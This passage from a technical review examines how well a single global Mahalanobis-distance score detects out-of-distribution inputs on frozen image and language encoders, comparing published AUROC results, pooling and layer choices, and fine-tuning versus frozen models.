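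Anyone who scales embeddings to unit length should also adjust the ridge. If embeddings have a length of about 28, a ridge of $10^{-4}$ after scaling acts like one of about 0.08 before it, so a comparison that keeps the ridge fixed changes both the length and the strength of regularization. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses a smaller ridge, $10^{-5}$, on its unit-length embeddings.

Scaling embeddings to unit length can also create a new low-variance direction. If the ID embeddings all lie at a similar angle to their mean, their coordinates along the mean direction are nearly equal after scaling. If that coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.0056, an OOD embedding that differs from the ID mean by 0.058 along this direction adds 107 to the score without a ridge, but 26 with a ridge of $10^{-4}$.

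## Results on image encoders

Most of the encoder comparisons so far used class labels. Barkley and colleagues tested the label-free global score on six frozen image encoders: the base versions of supervised ViT, DINO and DINOv2, and the small, base and large versions of DINOv3.

The team first tested the method on four collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the ID data, with the other three collections as OOD data, which made nine pairs. They fitted the Gaussian to embeddings of the ID training images, then compared the scores of ID test images with those of OOD test images.

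CIFAR and SVHN images are 32 by 32 pixels, CelebA images are larger, and the encoders take larger images still. Enlarging each image directly would leave the CelebA faces sharp and the CIFAR and SVHN images blurred, so a detector could succeed by measuring blur. Barkley and colleagues therefore shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging it. This removes the difference in blur, but encoders trained on sharp photographs then have to work with blurred ones.

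The harder tests use ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, as ID data. The OOD data are two near-OOD sets: SSB-hard, and NINCO, which has 5,879 photographs from 64 categories outside ImageNet. Here the team resized the pictures straight to 224 by 224 pixels, so differences in original resolution or compression might still help the detector. The AUROCs are:

| ID data | OOD data | Supervised ViT-B | DINO-B | DINOv2-B | DINOv3-S | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
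|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.942 | 0.761 | 0.829 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.952 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
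| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Average of the nine | | 0.978 | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | – | – | – | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | – | – | – | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

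The supervised ViT's nine AUROCs average 0.978, the figure in the table. Barkley and colleagues report an average of 0.989, which would put the model nearly level with the base-size DINOv3 at 0.990.

### Most of the small pairs are too easy

Every encoder scores at least 0.996 on seven of the nine small pairs, so these pairs can't be used to distinguish a good encoder from a mediocre one, yet they make up most of the average. The base-size DINOv3 leads the supervised ViT by an average of 0.012 across all nine pairs, but by 0.051 on the two that aren't saturated. Some of the easy pairs didn't need a pretrained encoder, since DiffPath, an older detector based on a diffusion model of images, scored at least 0.998 on all three CelebA pairs.

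CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the most informative of the nine. The older detectors in the same comparison range from 0.477 to 0.830 on it, while the global score on the large DINOv3 reaches 0.970.

The results on the other unsaturated pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, are strange. As DINOv3 grows, its AUROC falls from 0.997 to 0.983, so the share of image pairs it orders wrongly rises from 0.3% to 1.7%. The standard error is roughly 0.001 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 and about 26,000 SVHN test images, so the choice of test images can't explain the drop. DINO orders 24% of image pairs wrongly, but its AUROC rounds to 1 when SVHN supplies the ID data and CIFAR-10 the OOD data.

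The likely reason is that SVHN's house numbers vary much less than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) reports an effective rank of 9 for SVHN on a 512-dimensional CLIP encoder, so about nine directions hold most of the variance. A Gaussian fitted to SVHN is therefore narrow in nearly every direction, and a photograph of a frog falls outside it. A Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 is probably much wider, so part of the compact cluster of house numbers can fall inside it. For varied ID data, results should be closer to the first row of the table than to the fourth.

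### Size, width and training

On ImageNet-200, moving from the small DINOv3 model to the large one reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 28.6% to 13.5% on SSB-hard and from 30.0% to 9.2% on NINCO.

Even the large model would miss many OOD images in practice. Barkley and colleagues don't report FPR95 for images, but we can estimate it from AUROC. If ID and OOD scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.865 would correspond to an FPR95 of about 53%, and 0.908 to about 41%. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ID images would then accept roughly half of the images in SSB-hard.

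The three DINOv3 models are useful for comparing model sizes because all three were distilled from the same larger model. However, the larger of the three also have higher-dimensional embeddings, which could account for part of the improvement.

The four base-size encoders all have 768 dimensions, so width can't explain the large differences among them. AUROC ranges from 0.869 to 0.952 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 0.761 to 0.990 against SVHN. Training therefore matters, but newer encoders aren't always better. DINOv2 scores higher than the base-size DINOv3 on CIFAR-100 (0.952 to 0.923) but much lower on SVHN (0.829 to 0.990). The comparison is imperfect because Barkley and colleagues ran DINO and DINOv2 through a different software library, and the fixed ridge may affect some encoders more than others.

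Mahalanobis distance's rank among detectors also depends on how the encoder was trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier froze DINOv2 and CLIP encoders, trained 40 linear classifiers on top of them and compared 21 detectors. Their Mahalanobis scores use class means. On DINOv2 with far-OOD data, the version that scales embeddings to unit length was statistically tied for best on three of the four ID datasets. With near-OOD data, NECO and ViM did best. Both combine information from the classifier with how much of an embedding lies inside or outside the leading directions. On CLIP, other detectors did best however far the OOD data was from the ID data.

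Across 47 ImageNet classifiers and eight OOD sets, the unit-length Mahalanobis score was the best of 21 detectors in 34% of the classifier and OOD set combinations, more often than any other detector. The ordinary version was best in 6%. On small convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-scale data, the unit-length version was rarely among the best, so a ranking of detectors on one kind of encoder doesn't reliably predict their ranking on another.

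### Does near-OOD detection need fine-tuning?

In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued that large Vision Transformers need fine-tuning on the labelled ID classes to detect near-OOD images well. Barkley and colleagues point out that the evidence for this came from class-conditional Mahalanobis scores, so both the encoder and the detector used labels.

Barkley and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 on the frozen large DINOv3, which they describe as closely matching fine-tuned models. This figure comes from their other label-free detector, which uses a small diffusion model trained on the embeddings. They report no Mahalanobis result with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data.

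The global score's 0.970 on the reverse pair is not a substitute for the missing number, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and is much easier to describe with one Gaussian. Ren and colleagues found that the global score fell close to chance when CIFAR-100 was the ID data.

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of three encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the frozen encoders they trained a linear classifier with ID labels and used its outputs to detect OOD images, so only the encoder went without fine-tuning:

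| Encoder | Version | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet vs NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Frozen | 0.930 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Fine-tuned | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.888 |
| ViT-L | Frozen | 0.898 | 0.943 | 0.952 |
| ViT-L | Fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.913 |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B | Frozen | 0.892 | 0.966 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-50 + ViT-B | Fine-tuned | 0.962 | 0.985 | 0.929 |

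Fine-tuning helped the two encoders with Transformer layers on the CIFAR pairs but hurt them on NINCO. It hurt ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on every pair. The detector also differs in the CIFAR comparison, because Adaloglou and colleagues scored the fine-tuned CIFAR models with Mahalanobis distance. On NINCO they used the same kind of score for both versions, but the frozen encoders had learned the 21,000 categories of ImageNet-21K, which may include some of NINCO's.

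For CLIP's ViT-H, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder beat fine-tuning by an average of 7.3 percentage points over five OOD sets. Part of that gap may come from using different OOD scores, since Adaloglou and colleagues used raw class outputs for the frozen encoder and the highest class probability for the fine-tuned one.

Near-OOD detection therefore doesn't always require fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still has an advantage on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, the dataset pair at the centre of the dispute. The fine-tuned ViT-L wrongly orders 2.1% of pairs made up of one image from each dataset, compared with 5.7% for the diffusion-based detector on the frozen DINOv3. It is unknown how well the global score would separate these datasets on DINOv3, and the evidence from CLIP isn't encouraging.

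### CLIP encoders

Adaloglou and colleagues also tried three Mahalanobis scores on a frozen CLIP ViT-G, an encoder with 1.8 billion parameters that learned from two billion captioned images. The first is label-free and measures distance to the nearest k-means cluster centre, with as many clusters as there are real classes:

| ID data | OOD data | Nearest cluster centre | Nearest class mean | Relative score |
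|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.731 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.895 | 0.911 | 0.988 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.924 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.893 |

Replacing clusters with the real classes adds at most 0.016. Subtracting the global score adds much more, including 0.232 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which suggests that the global score is mostly noise on that pair. Adaloglou and colleagues didn't test the global score alone, but it would probably do poorly there, despite the size of the encoder.

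They also tested 25 encoders with a nearest-neighbour score. Among the CLIP models, those that classified ID images more accurately also detected OOD images better, with an $R^2$ above 0.92 on all four benchmarks. But accuracy is a poor predictor of how well Mahalanobis detectors work, so it would be risky to choose an encoder for one by its accuracy.

A direct test of one global Gaussian comes from Ahnouch and Elaachak. Their six image collections are COCO (photographs of everyday scenes), CIFAR-100, pets, flowers, textures and SVHN. They fitted the Gaussian to 2,500 images from COCO or CIFAR-100 and tested it on other images from the same collection, averaging the AUROC over five OOD collections. They also split the score into the leading directions, up to the effective rank, and the remaining ones:

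| Encoder | ID data | Full score | Leading directions | Remaining directions | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | COCO | 0.895 | 0.414 | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | 0.947 | 0.801 | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2-B | COCO | 0.974 | 0.167 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| DINOv2-B | CIFAR-100 | 0.907 | 0.212 | 0.916 | 0.954 |

So the label-free score can work on CLIP, at least when the OOD images come from a visibly different collection. The fitting sets were also small. With 2,500 images, sampling error alone would reduce the separation of a 768-dimensional Gaussian by about 17%.

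The split is strong evidence that the information separating OOD from ID images lies in directions of small variance. In three of the four cases the remaining directions match the full score to within 0.002, and in the fourth they do slightly better. On DINOv2, the leading directions rank the images in the wrong order. With COCO as ID, their AUROC is 0.167, so in five out of six pairs the OOD image lies closer to the mean in these directions than the ID image does. One would expect this reversal if the OOD images vary less than the ID data. It does little harm to the full score here because the remaining directions are far more numerous and separate the images well.

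The last column gives label-free results with embeddings scaled to unit length, which *Mahalanobis++* recommends for class-based scores. Scaling helps DINOv2 with CIFAR-100, hurts CLIP with COCO and hardly changes the other two results. Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the gain to OOD embeddings whose lengths differ from those of ID embeddings. Scaling barely changes the ranking of ID images, whose scores before and after have a correlation of 0.99. A user without OOD examples can't tell in advance whether scaling will help or hurt.

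Different encoders partly agree on which ID images are unusual. Ahnouch and Elaachak ranked the same 5,000 COCO images by global score on six encoders, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.62. The rankings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, which share neither training data nor objective, still had a correlation of 0.39. Switching encoders would therefore remove some false alarms, but others would probably remain. The score was almost unrelated to visual complexity, as measured by how well an image compresses.

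### A negative result with rare concepts

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for a single Gaussian on CLIP's ViT-L/14. The tests used COCO as ID data and OpenImages as OOD data, with overlapping categories removed. This is harder than detecting house numbers or textures, because both datasets contain ordinary photographs. AUROC was 0.860 and FPR95 was 67.8%, so the detector accepted about two-thirds of OOD images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ID images.

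That FPR95 is worse than the 55% we would expect from the same AUROC if the scores followed two normal distributions with equal variance. For DINOv2 with COCO, the same calculation gives almost exactly the 13% that Ahnouch and Elaachak measured. The estimates of 53% and 41% for the large DINOv3 could therefore be too low.

The Gaussian did even worse when Yu and colleagues kept only ID images of rare concepts, with AUROC falling to 0.784 and FPR95 rising to 75.1%. They found the same bias in COCO's captions, where the score separated common concepts from rare ones with an AUROC of 0.783. An unbiased score would give 0.5. Rare ID inputs therefore tend to get scores like those of OOD inputs, as one would expect when small groups of ID inputs lie far from a single mean.

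Their alternative whitens the embeddings in the same way, scales each one to unit length, and fits a mixture of many clusters to the resulting directions. This raised AUROC to 0.895 on all of COCO and 0.916 on the rare concepts, and lowered FPR95 to 48.0% and 33.5%, respectively. The length of a whitened embedding is its Mahalanobis distance, so the mixture detects OOD inputs better than the global score without using the length, which is all the global score uses. The two scores might therefore work well together, but Yu and colleagues didn't combine them. They also used COCO's validation images for both fitting and evaluation, which lowers the ID scores and makes the Gaussian look better than it would on new images.

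### Images altered to deceive the encoder

Someone who knows the encoder can also deliberately defeat a detector. Adaloglou and colleagues adjusted the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until each image's CLIP embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as that of a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image. On CLIP's ViT-G, 250 small steps lowered a nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 0.876 to 0.503. A version with smoother, less visible changes lowered it to 0.558.

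The attack alters an image so that its embedding points in the same direction as an ID embedding. This doesn't depend on how the detector scores embeddings, so the attack should also work against Mahalanobis distance. However, an unusual embedding length might still expose the altered image unless the detector scales embeddings to unit length. The study didn't test this.

### Medical images and the choice of layer

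All the results above use the encoder's final embedding. In medical images, the useful information can lie in earlier layers.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, studied chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, half of which they labelled by hand for pacemakers and other devices. They trained two convolutional networks to recognise fluid around the lungs on scans without devices, then presented scans with pacemakers as OOD. In a second task they trained on men's scans and presented women's. They computed a class-conditional score after every operation in the network:

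| Network | OOD scans | AUROC, last hidden layer | AUROC, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pacemakers | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| ResNet-18 | Women | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| VGG-16 | Pacemakers | 0.558 | 0.764 |
| VGG-16 | Women | 0.552 | 0.763 |

At the last hidden layer, where most studies measure the distance, detection was only slightly better than chance. The best layer also depended on the anomaly. In the ResNet, pacemakers were easiest to detect after operation 51 and women's scans after operation 44. Grey squares and white rings, which the researchers pasted onto scans, were also easiest to detect at different depths, and layer weights tuned for one made the other harder to detect.

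The problem is probably less severe for a frozen general-purpose encoder than in these results. A network trained for one diagnosis has little need to keep information about pacemakers in its last layer, while an encoder trained on varied images has to represent many kinds of object. But the problem still occurs with frozen encoders. On product defects, Rippel and colleagues got their best results from the seventh of nine levels. Barkley and colleagues used only the final embedding, so we don't know whether an earlier layer would improve DINO's poor result on house numbers.

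Other medical studies show that Mahalanobis distance can work on Transformer features, but none tests the plain global score. Di Salvo and colleagues' residual-based score beat detectors based on confidence, distance or reconstruction on three kinds of medical image. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which studies tissue slides from drug-safety tests, relies on class labels and measures the distance only to the predicted class.

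Using several layers adds little computation, because one pass through the encoder produces the features for all of them and each layer needs only its own mean and covariance. Choosing among the layers is difficult without OOD examples. Anthony and Kamnitsas identified the best layers in the table in hindsight, using the OOD scans.

Adding up the scores from all layers avoids having to choose one, but poor layers can make the sum a worse detector. For detecting pacemakers with the ResNet, the sum over all layers had an AUROC of 0.645, and leaving out the last hidden layer raised it to 0.714. Anthony and Kamnitsas also tried a separate detector for each of four stages of the network, flagging a scan if any of them did. With both kinds of OOD scan present, the balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of ID and OOD scans judged correctly) was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted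 sum. They picked the four thresholds using the same OOD tasks, so a hospital that hadn't yet seen its anomalies would probably get worse results.

With Rippel and colleagues' frozen encoder, summing the Mahalanobis distances over all nine levels worked almost as well as using the best single level, so summing over layers is a reasonable choice when the kind of anomaly is unknown.

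## Results on language encoders

Once a language model's token vectors are combined into one embedding, the global Mahalanobis score is computed the same way as for images. However, how they are combined can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

### From many token vectors to one

BERT and RoBERTa start every text with a CLS token, whose final state can serve as the embedding. Generative models such as Qwen3 have no such token. In these models, each token's state depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text, and some detectors use it as the embedding. Another option, which works with any model, is to average the states of all the tokens (mean pooling).

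Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide unusual tokens, as a two-dimensional example in *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows. Each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every OOD token is far from every ID token, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the mean can separate them.

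Mean pooling also makes the score depend on length. Suppose the token states vary independently around a common mean with covariance $C$. The average of $L$ tokens then has covariance $C/L$, so the embeddings of short texts scatter more widely. If half the ID texts have 5 tokens and half have 20, the fitted Gaussian has covariance $C/8$, and a text of $L$ tokens scores $8d/L$ on average. With $d = 768$, the short texts average 1,229 and the long ones 307, so the detector would flag ordinary short texts and accept many unusual long ones. Tokens in real sentences depend on each other, which should weaken the effect. Plotting score against length on held-out ID texts is an easy way to check for it.

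Language model embeddings also tend to vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. These directions dominate Euclidean distance but not Mahalanobis distance, so the choice of distance can matter a great deal on text. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) built a detector from distances at all 12 layers of BERT. On CLINC150, its AUROC was 0.553 with Euclidean distance and 0.767 with Mahalanobis distance.

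### The CLINC150 and SST benchmarks

Xu and colleagues set up the two tests that Barkley and colleagues later reused. In the first, the ID data are CLINC150's 15,000 training queries without their intent labels, and the OOD data are its out-of-scope queries. This is a near-OOD test because out-of-scope queries such as "how are my sports teams doing" are as short and informal as the in-scope ones and are also addressed to an assistant. A few of the labels are wrong, so even an ideal detector would fall short of an AUROC of 1. For example, Podolskiy and colleagues found a request for today's weather forecast among the out-of-scope queries, although weather is one of the intents.

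In the second test, the ID data are sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The OOD data are 500 texts from each of four other collections: 20 Newsgroups (forum posts), Multi30K (image captions), and RTE and SNLI, which are used to test whether one sentence follows from another. This is a far-OOD test, as the collections differ from SST in topic, length, style and perhaps formatting. For example, SST puts a space before the "'s" in "there's". A detector could therefore do well here without detecting that a text isn't about films.

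### The global score on BERT and Qwen3

Barkley and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to mean-pooled embeddings from each of four frozen models. The AUROCs are:

| Encoder | Embedding dimension | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 768 | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 2,048 | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2,560 | 0.903 | 0.951 |

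On CLINC150, the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 20.9% with BERT to 9.7% with the largest Qwen3. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the small difference between the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters could be chance, but the overall improvement is too large to be chance.

On SST, BERT beats all three Qwen3 models, leading the largest by 0.014, or roughly three standard errors. The difficulty of estimating the covariance of wider embeddings from limited data can't be the main reason, because the smallest Qwen3 has only 1,024 dimensions and still does worse than BERT. Mean pooling may suit BERT better, since each BERT token embedding reflects the whole sentence, while Qwen3's early token embeddings reflect only the beginning. Nobody has tested this explanation. BERT and Qwen3 also differ in their training data and objective, so the comparison can't isolate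 the effect of size.

An AUROC of 0.903 is still modest for practical use. If in-scope and out-of-scope scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope queries would also accept about 42% of out-of-scope ones. Barkley and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 87.2% for this model, but accepting every query would achieve 81.8%, because 4,500 of the 5,500 test queries are in scope. Their table lists the 87.2% beside accuracies of 71–76% from Xu and colleagues. Those must have been calculated differently, probably as an average over the two groups, because the best threshold can't do worse than accepting everything.

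### Combining layers and adapting the encoder

To find the best layer, Xu and colleagues first gave each layer's embeddings to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ID data. With BERT, the CLS token of the top layer worked best for SST, with an AUROC of 0.927. For CLINC150, the average token of the bottom layer worked best, but it reached only 0.646. A user would need OOD examples to know which to pick.

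They therefore computed a global Mahalanobis score $S_\ell$ at every layer and combined the scores:

$$S(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\, S_\ell(x)$$

A one-class support vector machine sets the weights $w_\ell$ using only ID data. Xu and colleagues discarded the labels and fitted one mean and one covariance per layer, although Barkley and colleagues describe the resulting distances as class-conditional.

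Xu and colleagues also adapted the encoders in two ways that need no class labels. The first continues the original training task, filling in hidden words, on ID texts. The second trains the encoder to distinguish ID texts from sentences in books and Wikipedia.

| Version of the encoder | BERT, CLINC150 | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, CLINC150 | RoBERTa, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.786 | 0.998 |
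| Hidden-word training on ID texts | 0.778 | 0.936 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Training against general text | 0.812 | 0.970 | 0.805 | 0.992 |
| Both | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.844 | 0.999 |

On frozen BERT, the single embedding used by Barkley and colleagues does better than these twelve layers, with 0.791 on CLINC150 and 0.965 on SST. Poor layers may add more noise than signal, or the ridge may have helped. The scoring method matters more than the number of layers. Xu and colleagues got 0.602 on CLINC150 when they gave the support vector machine the average token of BERT's last layer, probably the same embedding Barkley and colleagues used, without computing Mahalanobis distances.

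Barkley and colleagues leave the RoBERTa results out of their comparison, and these results change how it should be interpreted. Frozen RoBERTa has roughly a thirtieth of the parameters of the largest Qwen3 but reaches 0.998 on SST, so the far-OOD test was already nearly solved in 2021. Progress since then has been on CLINC150, where the frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 beats even the fully adapted RoBERTa by 0.059.

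Some errors on CLINC150 come from familiar phrasing. A single-layer BERT detector accepted a request for help with algebraic equations, probably because many in-scope queries also begin with "can you tell me how to". The twelve-layer version rejected that request, but both versions accepted a question about which oil is best for chicken, which is very close to in-scope requests for recipes.

### Encoders trained on the intents

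Fine-tuning with intent labels gives much better results on CLINC150. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues used class-conditional Mahalanobis distance and reported an AUROC of 0.973 for fine-tuned BERT and 0.984 for fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoBERTa's FPR95 was 7.3%, compared with the estimated 42% for the frozen Qwen3. These older results contradict Barkley and colleagues' conclusion that label-free detection on strong frozen models "rivals or outperforms" methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. Their conclusion does hold for the fine-tuned methods in their table, none of which used intent labels.

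The labels seem to help mainly by changing the encoder. After Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify intents, the global score did about as well as the class-conditional one, and it lost less accuracy when they reduced the training data. Fine-tuning placed the centres of different intents at nearly right angles to each other, and out-of-scope queries stood out in the low-variance directions only afterwards.

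Most of the remaining errors were requests close in meaning to ones the assistant supports. For example, the assistant can send a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message. A single Gaussian fitted to a frozen encoder's embeddings is even less likely to catch such a request, because nothing in its fitting data indicates that the difference between sending and reading matters.

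### Better pooling and what it detects

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared ways of pooling in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify SST reviews as positive or negative. They used class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Newsgroups as OOD:

| Tokens | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLS only | Last | 0.905 |
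| Average of all | Last | 0.932 |
| CLS only | Average of all | 0.943 |
| Average of all | First and last | 0.987 |
| Average of all | Average of all | 1.000 |

Averaging over both tokens and layers greatly improved detection here, but Xu and colleagues found that averaging the layers of frozen BERT worked worse than using the best single layer. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, because it trains the last layer to predict positive or negative, and that layer loses information that the earlier layers keep.

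Much of that information concerns style and length. A simple classifier predicted a sentence's length category correctly 49% of the time from the last-layer CLS embedding and 91% of the time from the fully averaged embedding. Averaging also improved detection mostly when the style changed. With SST as ID and IMDB as OOD, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.976, but on CLINC150 it rose only from 0.976 to 0.979. Both SST and IMDB consist of film reviews, though IMDB's are much longer, so flagging them may well be a false alarm in a system that rates film reviews.

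Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average with attention pooling, which lets some tokens count more. For a learned vector $w$, the weight of token $i$, whose state is $h_i$, is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, w^\top h_j)}$$

With $\beta = 0$, all tokens have equal weight and the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance on mean-pooled embeddings. Increasing $\beta$ shifts the weight toward the tokens most aligned with $w$. The detector learns many vectors $w$ from ID texts alone. To score a text, it measures how far the text's weighted average lies from the whole training corpus's weighted average along each vector, then adds up these distances.

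They tested it on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles from the XSUM dataset, with the encoder frozen after that training:

| OOD texts | AUROC, mean pooling | AUROC, attention pooling | FPR95, mean pooling | FPR95, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.864 | 0.985 | 64.0% | 5.8% |
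| Reddit stories | 0.986 | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The mean-pooled score already detects forum posts and dialogues but fails badly on news from other publishers. Since the mean-pooled and attention-pooled detectors had the same encoder and number of parameters, the token states must contain information about the publisher that the mean-pooled score misses. We can't tell whether attention pooling finds a change in subject matter or a publisher's boilerplate, such as a standard opening line.

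On an English–French translation model, attention pooling raised the average AUROC only from 0.710 to 0.748. Translation inputs are single sentences, so averaging may lose less information. Clustering in the embeddings may also limit the AUROC. *Rainproof* (2022) plots the encoder states of translation models and finds several separate groups, which a single mean describes poorly. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) addresses this problem in intent detection by using boundaries around several clusters instead of one.

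### Large language models as encoders

Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested frozen LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023). They computed the class-conditional Mahalanobis score on the last token's embedding. On far-OOD tests with SST or 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, every model had an AUROC of at least 0.991.

For near-OOD tests they took the banking and travel queries in CLINC150, used half the intents in each domain as ID and treated the other half as OOD. They also tried cosine distance, which compares only the angles between embeddings:

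| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |

The largest model did best, but the 30-billion-parameter model had a lower Mahalanobis AUROC than the 13-billion one in both domains. The small fitting set may have lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC. Liu and colleagues fitted the score on validation queries, of which CLINC150 has 20 per intent, so each domain had only about 150 ID queries for embeddings with at least 4,096 dimensions. In a related experiment with one example per intent, the Mahalanobis AUROC was exactly 0.5. A single example is its own class mean, so the within-class covariance is zero.

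Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's more evenly spread embeddings. For CLINC150 queries, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.47 on the smallest LLaMA and 0.999 on RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings all point in almost the same direction. This is a serious problem for cosine distance, but not for Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the common mean first. On frozen RoBERTa-large with SST as ID, Mahalanobis scored 0.971 and cosine 0.919. On the smallest LLaMA, they differed by at most 0.001.

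Compressing the model can undo part of the gain. Storing the weights of the smallest LLaMA as 8-bit integers lowered its Mahalanobis AUROC on SST from 0.991 to 0.955, while storing them as 16-bit numbers caused almost no loss.

### Subtracting the distance to general text

A text can be far from the ID mean for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as unusual length. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) correct for this with the label-free version of the relative score, which subtracts the text's distance to a background Gaussian fitted to a broad corpus.

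Ren and colleagues applied it to mean-pooled encoder states from a summarisation model trained on XSUM and an English–French translation model. The background corpora were C4, a large collection of web pages, and ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web sentences:

| Task | OOD texts | Global AUROC | AUROC with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 |
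| Summarisation | Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Summarisation | Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Later news test set | 0.534 | 0.798 |
| Translation | Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 |
| Translation | Medical texts | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Translation | Software texts | 0.828 | 0.959 |
| Translation | Law | 0.511 | 0.389 |

The background helps most where the plain score is weak. For translation, replacing ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 gave very similar results, so the exact choice of general text may not matter much.

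Legal texts are the exception, because their AUROC falls below 0.5 with the background. This means they tend to look more typical of the task than the ID test sentences do. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did. The training data for this translation task include parliamentary proceedings, so it is debatable whether legal texts are OOD here.

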